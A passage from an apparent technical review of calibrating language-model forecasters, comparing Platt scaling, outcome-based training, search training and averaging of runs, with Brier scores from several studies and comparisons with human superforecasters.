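The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for tests that compare training with an external calibrator using the same model, data and computing budget. The closest test so far comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a drug makes a particular gene more active in a particular line of cancer cells. The answers came from existing experiments, not future events, and exactly half of the hypotheses were true.

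| Model | As stated | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning, trained | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning, trained | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |

All four untrained models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 50%. Their main fault was that their probabilities were too low on average, a no-bias in the terms used here, though Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

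Platt scaling alone achieved 73% of the improvement from training for the version without reasoning, and 91% for the version with reasoning. It used about 1,000 hypotheses with known answers in each of three fields, compared with 32,000 for training. Applying Platt scaling after training added almost nothing. Training also improved discrimination, raising the AUC of the version without reasoning from 0.66 to 0.77.

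When Igoe and colleagues trained a variant of the model on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The variant trained without human genetics scored 0.299 on that field, still worse than answering 50% every time. A model can apparently learn how confident to be in general, but it has to learn what counts as good evidence separately for each field.

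### Teaching the model to search

A recalibration formula can't give a model new information, and training on fixed news summaries can only improve how the model uses them. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a model to choose its own searches as well as make forecasts. They divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from not finding relevant articles, and a reporting gap, which comes from turning the articles it found into the wrong probability. The reward depends only on the final forecast, so training can reduce either gap.

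Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates before each event resolved. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. These scores add up the errors over all the options in a question, so they aren't comparable with the yes/no scores above. To test searching and forecasting separately, they swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models, and found that training had improved both. Training on several dates for each event worked better than training on one.

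### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging a model's answers mainly removes noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' untrained model from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training. Its calibration error barely changed, from 0.110 to 0.107, because the five answers were biased in the same direction.

Averaging more runs soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce the error they share. Suppose all runs share an error of 10 points on a question, and each also has an independent error of about 7 points. The average squared error is 0.0149 for one run and 0.0105 for ten, and more runs can never bring it below 0.0100. Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on market questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and only slightly between five and 15. Combining models from different developers helps only to the extent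 that their mistakes differ, and these models share many mistakes. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained with different rewards, but they haven't tested this.

Asking a language model to combine the forecasts can be worse than averaging them. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a model that read ten forecasts and then wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervising agent beat the average by looking up the disputed facts and changing the forecast only when it was highly confident. Murphy tried a similar method and found it worse than averaging. Murphy also tested a formula that pulls the average towards 50% when the runs disagree, but it worked best with the pull set to zero.

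### When a correction expires

A fitted slope applies to one model, with one prompt and one way of combining runs. Because models differ in the size and even the direction of their errors, every new version needs a new fit, which requires questions with known outcomes.

For the 35/65 forecaster from the first section, whose true slope is 2.24, the estimated slope would typically be off by 0.4 with 100 resolved questions and by 0.13 with 1,000. Live questions take weeks or months to resolve, and the developer may have released another version by then. Backtesting is faster, but any leakage makes the estimated slope too high. A fixed slope avoids the wait, as long as someone has checked that the new model still errs in the same direction.

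### The same corrections on human forecasts

Platt scaling works on people's probabilities as well as machines', which complicates comparisons between the two. The AIA Forecaster with its supervisor scored 0.1125 before Platt scaling, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110, and 0.1076 after it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison arguably requires correcting both sides. They report that their system still scored better when they also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median forecasts, using the slope that worked best for those forecasts (1.72).

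Combining forecasts also helps with both people and models, but the choice between median and mean matters more for people. On the same benchmark, the median forecast of a public survey scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159, with about 49 answers per question. For ten runs of the AIA Forecaster, the median scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140. Members of the public disagree widely, and a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot, whereas runs of one model rarely differ enough for this to happen.

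Training on outcomes has no close human equivalent. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had to wait for a question to resolve before receiving a score. A model in training can forecast each of several thousand resolved questions eight times and have every forecast scored immediately.
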